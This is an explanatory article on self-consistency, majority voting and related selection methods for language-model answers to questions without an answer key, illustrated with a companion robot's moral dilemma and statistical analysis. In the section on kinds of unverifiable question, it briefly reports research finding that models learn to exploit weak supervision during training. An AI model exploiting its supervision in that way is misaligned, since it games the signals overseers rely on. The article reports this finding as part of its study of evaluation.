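# Self-Consistency and Majority Voting over a Language Model's Own Answers When No Answer Key Exists

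## What makes a question unverifiable, and what could a better answer to it mean?

Self-consistency is a method for getting one answer out of a large language model. The model answers the same question many times, usually with written reasoning, and the most frequent final answer becomes the reply. On mathematics problems this often raises accuracy, which researchers can measure with an answer key. Many of the questions people ask these models have no key. Nobody can yet look up the result of next year's election, and no reference book settles whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. Taking a majority vote is just as easy for such questions, but it is harder to establish whether the vote improves the answer, and for some questions it is unclear what an improvement would be.

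Ng and Kasneci (2026) put questions of this sort to four models in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*. In one question, a companion robot in a family home can hold only one ten-minute calming session before it shuts down for the night. A ten-year-old on the autism spectrum is in acute distress, and a grandparent in their seventies with mild dementia risks a night of agitation and confusion. Whoever goes without the session will have a bad night and a harder day after it. Suppose a model answers this question ten times, picking the child seven times and the grandparent three times.

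The 7 to 3 split is fairly weak evidence about the model. A model with no leaning, equally likely to give either answer each time, would produce a split at least that lopsided in about 34% of trials. A hundred answers, the number Ng and Kasneci collected for each version of each dilemma, would measure the leaning much more precisely, but would not show whether it is any guide to what the robot ought to do. Often there is no split to interpret, since all hundred answers were the same in 302 of the 576 combinations of model, dilemma, prompt and country that Ng and Kasneci tested.

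### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. According to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step and draws one from that distribution. One complete answer produced this way is called a sample. Because each draw involves chance, two samples can differ even when the question is exactly the same.

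Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each sample. The model first computes a raw score for every token, and the software divides those scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, according to the programming tutorial site Real Python. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

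Suppose that in the robot's dilemma, a model at temperature 1 gives "child" a probability of 70% and "grandparent" 30%, and that it answers with no preamble. The same model would pick the child about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, 99% at 0.2, and 60% at 2. The 7 to 3 split therefore depends on both the model and the temperature. Anyone who reads it as the model being 70% sure has to explain why lowering the temperature to 0.2 would make the model 99% sure. Measurements on real models agree with the arithmetic. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several OpenAI models' answers to a moral questionnaire rapidly became less repeatable as temperature rose.

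At temperature zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so in principle every sample should be the same. Models that run on a company's servers can still vary, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its study of moral dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran 100 moral scenarios three times on each of five models, three of them at temperature zero and two at their providers' default settings. The yes-or-no verdict changed between runs on zero to seven of the scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any value other than 1.0 on models it released after Claude Opus 4.6. For models that allow a choice, the AI company Cohere sensibly advises low temperatures for tasks that have a "correct" answer,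 but this advice is of little help with the question about the child and the grandparent.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of reasoning, before answering. A user can request one in the prompt, as Ng and Kasneci did in some conditions by asking for four or five short steps, or can switch on a provider's "thinking" mode. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a sample that happens to start with the child's distress may reach a different verdict from one that starts with the grandparent wandering the house. Even so, when Madur compared the same models with reasoning off and on, the majority verdict changed on only 1% to 9% of scenarios, while the ethical theory that the model named as its basis changed on 9% to 19%.

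### Three kinds of question without a key

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can check yet, or that would take too much effort or money to check. Examples include forecasts, obscure facts, and long technical arguments that few people are competent to review. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) point out in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that strong supervision for difficult tasks is often unavailable, and that models learn to exploit the weak supervision used to train them instead.

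Informed people continue to disagree about contested questions and may also dispute whether a correct answer exists, so more time or money does not settle them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) studied 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They write that "correctness" is undefined for such judgments, so a researcher cannot dismiss a changed verdict as an ordinary error around a known truth. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly draw on political philosophy to argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, except in extreme cases.

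Requests for advice raise another difficulty, because good answers can differ without disagreeing. Someone who asks how to tell a sister that they will miss her wedding could receive five such replies. A plain majority vote cannot choose among them, since no two will match word for word. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as strictly limited to tasks whose candidate answers can match exactly, such as arithmetic and multiple choice. Researchers can still examine whether free-form answers are similar in substance. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) drew ten long answers per question at temperature 0.9, inferred which values each answer favoured, and correlated the results. The values were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public questions such as crime, technology and politics.

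Real questions often mix these kinds. Whether a city should expand its car-free streets depends partly on a forecast of traffic and shop sales, which will resolve in time, and partly on how much weight drivers' convenience deserves, which may remain in dispute. A majority answer to the whole question doesn't show which part the samples agreed on.

### Testing with a hidden key

Researchers need known answers to measure whether voting helps when there is no answer key, so they usually choose questions they can already answer, hide the answers from the model and the voting rule, and score the results afterwards. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) used yes-or-no questions on general facts, common sense and expert knowledge, and forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended. *Probing LLM World Models* (Chuang, Narendran and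 colleagues) used estimates, such as the number of marbles that fit in a cup, and predictions about the 2024 US presidential election.

For forecasts and obscure facts, questions with recorded answers that the model hasn't seen are a good stand-in for questions that can't be checked. Asking a model about last spring, when its training stopped the winter before, poses much the same task as asking it about next spring. Questions with a clear recorded outcome may be easier or tidier than the ones people most want answered, which creates some risk of selection bias, but the method does the same job in both settings.

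The stand-in is much weaker for contested questions. The main result of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues was that more samples brought more consensus but no more correctness. In the robot's dilemma, anyone can count how often the samples agree, but nobody can measure correctness unless somebody first supplies a standard. An encyclopedia will normally settle an argument over a date, but two people who argue over the child and the grandparent may already agree on every relevant fact. A test on factual questions also detects only shared factual mistakes, so a model that systematically gives too much or too little weight to youth could get a perfect score. Poor results for voting on hidden-key questions are therefore a reason for caution about voting on moral ones, while good results would be only slight encouragement.

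### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers need some way to score answers to moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference standard drawn from crowds or experts, and 28 tested consistency.

Agreement with most people measures how well a model conforms to the majority opinion among the people researchers asked. This measure is inexpensive and can catch verdicts that nearly everyone would find bizarre, but it treats majority opinion as the truth. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation (attaching labels to examples), criticises the common practice of treating disagreement among annotators as noise for a majority vote to remove. On a contested question, that disagreement may be the most informative part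 of the data.

Agreement with experts measures how closely an answer matches trained judgment, so its value depends on what the training covers. A dementia nurse knows better than most people what a missed calming session does to a patient, which is relevant to the robot's choice. It is less clear that the nurse has special authority on whether a child's distress counts for more than an old person's. When specialists disagree, this standard has the same problem as a popular vote.

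A model can be judged by whether its answers match the spread of human opinion, which avoids choosing one answer as the best. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani's *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), half of a population wants car-free streets expanded broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. A model meets the standard if its samples fall in roughly those proportions. Wu and Bodhwani insist that any claim that a model does this must name the people it refers to. In their example of what can go wrong, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose yes. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the combined figure of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

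Stability is how often repeating the procedure gives the same answer, and measuring it requires no human reference. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each Reddit post through four models three times. The three verdicts were not all the same on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model. For a subset, they drew fifteen samples and computed normalised entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k / log K, where p_k is the share of samples that gave verdict k and K is the number of possible verdicts. The measure is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they spread evenly over every option. With the study's five verdicts, a 7 to 3 split would score 0.38. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157, so on most posts their verdicts were much more consistent than those of the model in the robot example.

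A model is coherent if it treats like cases alike across related questions. Madur presented ten scenarios in two wordings each, and every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs. On the Reddit posts, small surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than rerunning the question did, but retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the task instructions had an even larger effect, and verdicts under differently structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. A model can thus give stable verdicts when the same question is repeated but change many of them when the story is retold or the prompt is restructured. Coherence alone is not enough, since a model that always sides with the younger person is perfectly coherent. Snoswell and colleagues would therefore also require, among other things, that verdicts stay within a range that reasonable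 people could accept and come with adequate reasons. Only ten of the papers in their survey tested whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense.

### Stability and accuracy

Stability is the easiest of these measures to mistake for accuracy, because people who keep giving the same answer tend to sound as if they know. Language models can consistently give the same wrong answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Given an unfamiliar version with the same logic, groups of models in reasoning mode reached near-total agreement, mostly on wrong answers. Written reasoning may make this worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a chain of reasoning, and wrong answers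 clustered more tightly with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Models can agree even when no right answer exists. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Different models' choices still correlated, in some pairs as strongly as 0.35. The conference version of that paper, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests using agreement as a warning that a question needs checking by other means.

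The robot's dilemma can illustrate the difference between stability and accuracy. Suppose each sample independently favours the child with probability 70%. Two single samples will then match 58% of the time. The majority of eleven samples will favour the child 92% of the time, and two such majority votes will match 86% of the time. If an answer key existed and its answer were the child, voting would raise accuracy from 70% to 92%. If its answer were the grandparent, voting would increase stability by the same amount but cut accuracy from 30% to 8%.

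The same change can be scored on every substitute for an answer key at once. Suppose 60% of the public would help the child and 40% the grandparent, while most specialists would help the grandparent. Suppose also that the model's probability of choosing the child drops to 40% when the dilemma is reworded without changing its substance.

| Standard | One sample | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|
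| Matches the view of most people | 70% | 92% |
| Matches the view of most experts | 30% | 8% |
| Gap from the public's 60–40 split | 10 points | 32 points |
| Stability: two runs give the same answer | 58% | 86% |
| Coherence: both wordings get the same answer | 46% | 29% |

Voting improves the answer by two of these standards and worsens it by three. The fall in coherence is perhaps the least expected of these changes. Single samples from the two wordings agree a little under half the time, largely by chance. Voting removes this chance agreement because it consistently picks the child under one wording and the grandparent under the other.

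## How do majority voting and universal self-consistency turn many samples into one answer?

### Sampling, extracting and counting

A majority vote needs final answers that a program can compare. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed the model a few worked examples before the question so that it would write out its reasoning and end with a short answer. They drew 40 samples at a moderate temperature. A short program then searched each sample for the words "The answer is", kept only the text that followed, and counted how often each final answer occurred.

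In one of the paper's problems, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile ride and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding (answering at temperature zero), the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sample subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both reached 25, so they counted as two votes for the same answer despite different reasoning.

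Write a_i for the final answer of sample i, and m for the number of samples. Self-consistency returns

â = arg max_a Σ_{i=1}^{m} 1(a_i = a),

where 1(a_i = a) equals 1 if sample i gave answer a and 0 otherwise, and "arg max" picks the answer with the largest total. The count also estimates a probability. If r stands for a line of reasoning and q for the question, the model's overall probability of ending at answer a is

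P(a | q) = Σ_r P(r, a | q),

a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead there. Nobody can list them all, but the share of samples that end at a is an estimate of the sum.

A vote can therefore differ from the greedy answer. Suppose the model's reasoning about the robot's dilemma can begin with any of six words. One has a probability of 30% and leads the model to choose the grandparent. The other five have 14% each and lead it to choose the child, for different reasons. Greedy decoding starts with the 30% word and picks the grandparent. A vote over many samples will almost certainly pick the child, because the five words that lead there have a combined probability of 70%. Even without an answer key, the vote is useful because it measures where the model's reasoning usually leads, rather than following a single line of reasoning as greedy decoding does.

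In 2022, a vote over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues advised starting with five or ten samples, which usually bring most of the benefit. Newer models have little room to improve on that test. LLaMA 3.3 70B scored 95.9% with one sample and 96.9% with a vote over ten, as Oh and Lee found in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025).

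Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sample by the probability the model assigned it. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as with a plain count, because the adjusted probabilities were very similar. They did not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the correct solutions agreed with each other more often.

### Why right answers might win

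Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is plausible in arithmetic, where different mistakes often give different answers. Someone who forgets Henry's second stop gets 40, someone who forgets the first gets 45, and a slip in subtraction could give almost any number. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors spread evenly over ten wrong numbers, each wrong number gets only 7% of the samples, so the right answer easily wins the vote even though most samples are wrong.

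Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how much this scatter contributes, using 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The vote levelled off at 45% accuracy, but the model was right in more than half of its samples on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems that the model usually got wrong.

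On a yes-or-no question, all wrong samples give the same answer, so the right answer wins a vote over many samples only if the model gives it more than half the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that the more probable of two answers wins with a probability approaching 1 as samples accumulate. Voting still helped on some two-option tasks in 2022. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 75.3% to 81.6%. But on a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, a smaller model called UL2 scored 50.4% before voting and 50.5% after, as one would expect if it were guessing.

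Wrong answers can't scatter on such questions, so there must be another reason to trust the vote. For StrategyQA, the reason is probably that the model knows many relevant facts. One question asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. One sample recalled that Albany, New York, is larger, and another compared two population figures that were slightly wrong. Both answered no because each drew on the real difference in size between the cities.

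To justify voting on the robot's dilemma, we would have to assume that good considerations lead the model to the right choice more often than bad ones lead it away. This could be true, since a model trained on a lot of careful moral argument may well find more routes to a defensible verdict than to an indefensible one. But moral errors don't necessarily vary between samples as arithmetic slips do. If a model gives too much weight to youth, it may do so whether it starts from the child's distress, the grandparent's confusion or the family's sleep, and every sample would then repeat the error. The case for voting therefore depends on the model already leaning the right way on this question, which counting more samples cannot test.

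### Letting the model choose

Free-form replies, such as the advice about missing a sister's wedding, contain no final answer for a program to match and no number for it to average. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) had the model compare the replies itself. They usually drew eight samples, numbered them, and put them all into a new prompt with the question. The prompt ended with the instruction "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." The model named one response, which became the answer.

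One question was where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One response listed Japan, China and the United Kingdom, another Japan, China and India, and a third Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. No two lists were the same, but the model chose a response whose countries appeared most often across the candidates. This is a reasonable way to define a majority when no answers match exactly.

The two methods gave similar results on tasks where ordinary voting was possible. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.4% with an ordinary vote and 90.2% with universal self-consistency. Chen and colleagues also tested universal self-consistency on summarizing government reports and television episodes, and on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that measure whether models repeat common human falsehoods. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The last column gives the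 score of an ideal selector that always picks the best of the eight samples.

| Task (PaLM 2-L) | Greedy answer | Universal self-consistency | Ideal selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports, ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 40.2 | 46.1 |
| Television episodes, ROUGE-1 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 36.9 |
| TruthfulQA, answers judged true | 62.1% | 67.7% | 93.8% |

The method helped on all three, most clearly on TruthfulQA, although the improvement there was smaller with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, from 79.8% to 82.5%. These gains were much smaller than the remaining gap to the ideal selector. On about a quarter of the TruthfulQA questions, PaLM 2-L produced at least one answer judged true but selected a different one. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the judge was a language model about 90% to 95% accurate, and it had eight chances per question to accept a false answer as true. Still, the most consistent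 response was often not the best one available. For government reports, asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one raised the score from 40.2 to 42.4.

Universal self-consistency is also limited because all the candidates must fit into one prompt and models count imperfectly. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues gave the model 16 candidates, and scores on television summaries stopped improving beyond five candidates. Majority voting has neither problem, and the winning answer's share of the votes gives a rough measure of confidence, which universal self-consistency does not provide.

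Models sometimes favour a candidate because of its position in a list. Chen and colleagues shuffled the candidates into five random orders and found little effect on average scores. The TruthfulQA score, for instance, averaged 68.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But the order could still change the choice on individual questions, since such changes can cancel out in an average over hundreds of questions. A person who asks one moral question could therefore get an answer that depends on the order.

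For contested questions, the most serious problem is that the same model writes the answers and selects among them. A program that counts answers ignores their merits, but a model's selection may be influenced by the arguments it reads. Oh and Lee observed that when universal self-consistency picks a more accurate response that disagrees with the majority, it often relies on the model's own reasoning. This is useful in mathematics, but suppose five of eight samples favour the grandparent and the model, asked to pick the most consistent response, selects one favouring the child because of its argument. The model returns the number of the selected response, and the user cannot tell whether that choice reflects the majority or the model's preference. Using a different model to select the response would introduce that model's preferences instead.

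Researchers have also used the method in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a version for free-form social tasks in which the selected response earns a reward of 1 and any response that differs from it earns 0. Any bias in the selection could then affect the model's future answers as well as the current one.

### Writing a new answer from the samples

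Selecting one response discards whatever is good in the others. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-grained self-consistency in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*. This method asks the model to identify what several samples have in common and write a new answer from it. They usually gave the model five samples. An optional filter first removes the samples that overlap least with the rest.

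Synthesis did better than selection on most of the tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 solved 69.8% with a randomly chosen sample, 70.5% with universal self-consistency and 74.5% with the fine-grained method. The difference was greatest when most of the samples were wrong. If only one of five programs worked, universal self-consistency found it 13.9% of the time, which is worse than picking at random, while the fine-grained method produced a working program 27.9% of the time. When all five samples had failed, the fine-grained method still produced a working program in 1.1% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 2.2% with GPT-4, which no selection rule can do. Like universal self-consistency, it got worse when it had to read 16 samples.

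An example from their news summaries shows that the new answer is only loosely a vote. Of five summaries about the tennis player Andy Murray's coming wedding, three gave the day, Saturday, and only one called him the British number one. The combined summary was fuller than most of the originals, but it included his ranking and left out the day. Choosing details by majority vote would have kept the day and dropped the ranking.

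Combining samples does little harm in a news summary, because a reader can check each detail against the article. A moral answer is harder to check piece by piece. If five samples recommend helping the child because the child is already distressed, and three recommend helping the grandparent because of the danger of a fall, a combined answer might recommend helping the child and add precautions for the grandparent. That may be better advice than any of the eight samples. But the combined answer could also join a verdict to reasons that don't support it, or present a compromise found in none of the samples as though it were the consensus. Selecting one sample at least returns an answer that the model produced as a whole.

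### Selecting by similarity

Latent self-consistency avoids asking the model for an opinion about the candidates. Oh and Lee, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, add six specially trained tokens to the end of each response and read off the model's internal representation of them. The result is a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the response concluded. They trained the tokens on mathematics, trivia and exam questions so that responses with the same final answer would have similar embeddings. If S_ij is the similarity between responses i and j, and N is the number of responses, response i scores

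w_i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(S_ij / 0.5),

and the response with the highest score wins. The exponential makes close neighbours count for much more than distant ones, so a few odd responses have little influence. The procedure adds less than 1% to running time, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency.

Oh and Lee separately measured how often the chosen response belonged to the largest group of samples and how often it was true. For long answers, GPT-4.1 grouped ten responses by the meaning of their conclusions, with instructions to ignore truthfulness. Latent self-consistency chose from the largest group 97.8% of the time on short-answer tests and 92.4% on long-answer tests, compared with 88.2% and 79.6% for universal self-consistency. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because their prompt for universal self-consistency asked for the most "consistent and plausible"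 response, which required the model to judge plausibility as well as look for a majority.

The results for free-form answers on TruthfulQA were as follows.

| Model | In largest group: latent | In largest group: universal | True: one sample | True: latent | True: universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 93.0% | 81.0% | 39.9% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.0% | 76.5% | 43.6% | 44.9% | 43.1% |
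| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 94.1% | 86.5% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 50.6% |

Latent self-consistency found the majority far more reliably, but its answers were only one to four percentage points more likely to be true than a single sample. With two of the three models, universal self-consistency chose the majority answer less often but a true answer slightly more often. Another table in Oh and Lee's appendix gives much higher truth scores for latent self-consistency on the same benchmark, between 76% and 81%, so the exact scores are uncertain. Even those scores are well below the rate at which it found the majority. Oh and Lee reasonably conclude that when a method finds the majority but the answer is wrong, the problem lies in the samples, not the selector. A better selector would therefore help little when a model's most common answer is a popular misconception.

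### Eight answers and two majorities

These measurements assume that the samples have a largest group. Numbers are usually easy to group, since "18" and "$18" are clearly the same answer to a question about dollars. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that when it is unclear which answers are equivalent, extra votes can produce a confident shared error. With moral answers, the verdict can depend on how the replies are grouped. Suppose a model gives these eight replies to the robot's dilemma.

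| | Reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help the child, who is in distress right now. | Child | Distress now |
| 2 | The child, because that crisis has already begun. | Child | Distress now |
| 3 | The child, who can't calm down alone. | Child | Less able to cope |
| 4 | The child. A ten-year-old has fewer ways to cope. | Child | Less able to cope |
| 5 | The child, or nobody in the house will sleep. | Child | Family's sleep |
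| 6 | The grandparent, who could get up confused and fall. | Grandparent | Risk of injury |
| 7 | The grandparent. A bad night could end in an injury. | Grandparent | Risk of injury |
| 8 | The grandparent, since wandering in the dark is dangerous. | Grandparent | Risk of injury |

The child wins five to three if we group the replies by verdict. When we group them by reason instead, the largest group is the three replies that cite the risk of injury, so a method that returns a member of the largest group will recommend the grandparent. Someone could object that replies 1 to 4 all express the idea that the child needs the help more. Merging them makes a group of four, and the method will then recommend the child.

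Using similarity scores still requires this choice. Suppose that two replies have a similarity of 1 if they share a verdict and reason, s if they share only a verdict, and 0 if their verdicts differ. If we add the similarities without the exponential for simplicity, Reply 1 has one full match and three partial ones, for a total of 1 + 3s, while Reply 6 has two full matches, for a total of 2. The child wins if s is greater than one third, and the grandparent wins if it is less. Training on final answers, as Oh and Lee do, would probably raise s and favour grouping by verdict. Embeddings that respond more to topic and wording might put the three replies about falls very close together. Neither setting is a mistake, but few users would guess that the value of s could determine which family member gets help.

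Universal self-consistency leaves the selector to decide how to group the replies, since "most consistent" could refer to their verdicts or their reasons. Grouping by verdict is the natural choice if a robot has to act, but grouping by reason is more useful if a family wants to know which consideration the model raises most often. Whoever runs the vote should fix the grouping before seeing the replies, because otherwise they can easily choose the one that gives the result they prefer.

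### The model's most typical answer

Once the grouping is fixed, more samples make the result of a vote more predictable. By the law of large numbers, the share of samples in each group approaches the model's own probability of producing an answer from that group. Unless two groups tie for first place, the winner of the vote therefore approaches

a* = arg max_a P(a | q),

the answer that the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick prove this for votes of the usual kind. It follows that accuracy on a single question approaches 100% if the model's most common answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer, and show that the approach is exponentially fast in either case. The second case is not rare, especially on hard questions, where *When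 Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy.

A majority vote over enough samples turns even a slight leaning into a nearly certain result. Suppose each sample has a 55% chance of favouring the child. A vote over 11 samples will pick the child about 63% of the time, a vote over 101 about 84%, and a vote over 1,001 more than 99.9%. Someone who runs the largest vote repeatedly will nearly always get the same verdict, and could easily conclude that the model strongly favours the child when its samples are almost evenly split.

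If the model answers with a single word and no reasoning, a large vote is unnecessary. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities but not their order, so a very large vote would pick the same word the model gives at temperature zero. Forty samples would then only approximate what one greedy answer gives directly. Voting can give a different result only when several routes lead to the same answer, as in the example with six openings.

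The other selection rules have a similar target. With many samples, latent self-consistency looks for the response with the highest average similarity score against everything else the model might write. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes this kind of selection as finding the dominant region in a space of meanings. Universal self-consistency aims for the same kind of answer but has no comparable guarantee, because the model may miscount or be biased towards another response. Fine-grained self-consistency can produce an answer that isn't among the samples, but its instructions also direct the model towards what the samples share.

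A model's typical answer can be much worse than its best. In Bay and Yearick's data, the right answer appeared among the 256 samples for 88% of the problems, but the vote returned it for 45%. In mathematics, a checker could recover many of the missed answers. If one sample in a hundred contains the suggestion that the child and the grandparent could sit together for the same calming session, a person who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing it, and a person who takes a vote over a hundred samples has almost no chance.

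## When is a majority more reliable than a single vote?

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic answer, his jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two alternatives by majority vote, where exactly one alternative is correct. The theorem assumes competence, meaning that every voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of voting correctly, and independence, meaning that knowing whether some voters are right gives no information about whether the others are. If both premises hold, larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority than smaller ones, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

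For an odd number of voters N, the probability that the majority is right is

P_N(p) = Σ_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^{N−k},

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k voters are right. A few values show how strong the effect is in both directions.

| Accuracy of one vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

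If voters err independently, even those who are each right only 51% of the time form a reliable majority when there are enough of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that a majority vote among 100,000 such voters would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a reason to doubt the premises, since real electorates are plainly not infallible.

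Adding voters makes a majority more reliable when each voter is right more than half the time. Two extra voters can change the verdict of an odd-sized group only if one side led by a single vote. In that case, two correct votes overturn a wrong verdict, and two wrong votes overturn a correct one. If each voter is right with probability p, these corrections and errors occur in the ratio p to 1 − p. At 60% accuracy, an extra pair corrects three verdicts for every two it spoils, so adding it helps on average. At 40%, the ratio is reversed and each extra pair does harm on average.

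The theorem assumes that one alternative is correct, which is disputed for moral questions. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes List and Goodin's extension to more than two alternatives, in which each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct alternative than any single incorrect one.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually report a language model's accuracy as an average over many questions. An average above one half isn't enough to satisfy Condorcet's competence premise, because each vote is on a single question.

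Suppose that a single sample is right 80% of the time on 60% of questions, and 30% of the time on the rest. One sample then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. A vote of unlimited size gets all the easier questions right and all the harder ones wrong, so it also scores 60%. Smaller votes do slightly better. Accuracy rises to 63% with five samples, then falls to 62% with eleven and 60% with 101. At first the gains on the easier questions outweigh the losses on the harder ones. But accuracy on the easier questions soon gets so close to 100% that it can barely rise, while accuracy on the harder ones is still falling.

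*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course* (Liu, 2026), which includes this same mixture, shows that knowing the accuracy of a single sample helps very little in predicting the effect of voting. Liu constructed five sets of two-answer questions, and on each set a single sample is right exactly 75% of the time.

| How often a single sample is right | 11 samples | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|
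| Always on 75% of questions, never on 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Always on 67%, a quarter of the time on 33% | 68% | 67% |
| 90% of the time on 70%, 40% of the time on 30% | 77% | 70% |
| Always on 58%, 60% of the time on 21%, 20% of the time on 21% | 74% | 79% |
| Always on 49%, 51% of the time on 51% | 76% | 100% |

In the long run, voting hurts on the third set and helps on the fourth, but a researcher who tested only eleven samples would think the opposite. Real models can show such reversals too. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need* (2024) found that extra calls raised accuracy on easy queries and lowered it on difficult ones, and it used the balance between the two to predict the best number of calls.

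Making that prediction requires knowing which queries are easy, and without an answer key, the votes don't show which ones are. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the size of a split has the same distribution whether each sample is right with probability p or with probability 1 − p. Ten samples divide 7 to 3 just as often on a question where the model is right 30% of the time as on one where it is right 70%.

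### Correlation and the effective number of samples

Mixing easier and harder questions also makes samples correlated, even though the model generates them separately. If the first sample is right, the question is more likely to be an easy one, so the second sample is also more likely to be right. In the 80% and 30% example, the second sample is right 70% of the time after a correct first sample and 45% of the time after a wrong one.

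If q is the model's probability of being right on a given question, and μ is the average of q over all questions, the correlation between two samples is

ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ)),

as Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives. In the example this is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25.

Correlation limits what averaging can achieve. Take N judgments, each with variance σ², where every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, all divided by N²:

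Var(average) = (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

The term with N in the denominator comes from sampling noise, the error that varies from sample to sample. This term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The remaining term, σ²ρ, comes from error that all the samples share, so averaging doesn't remove it.

The average of n independent judgments has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of samples,

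n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, 11 samples are worth 3.1 independent ones, 101 samples are worth 3.9, and the limit is 4. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces 101 samples to about 17. The formula applies equally to a panel of different models, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. Different models can share errors because they often have similar training data and alignment biases, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, note.

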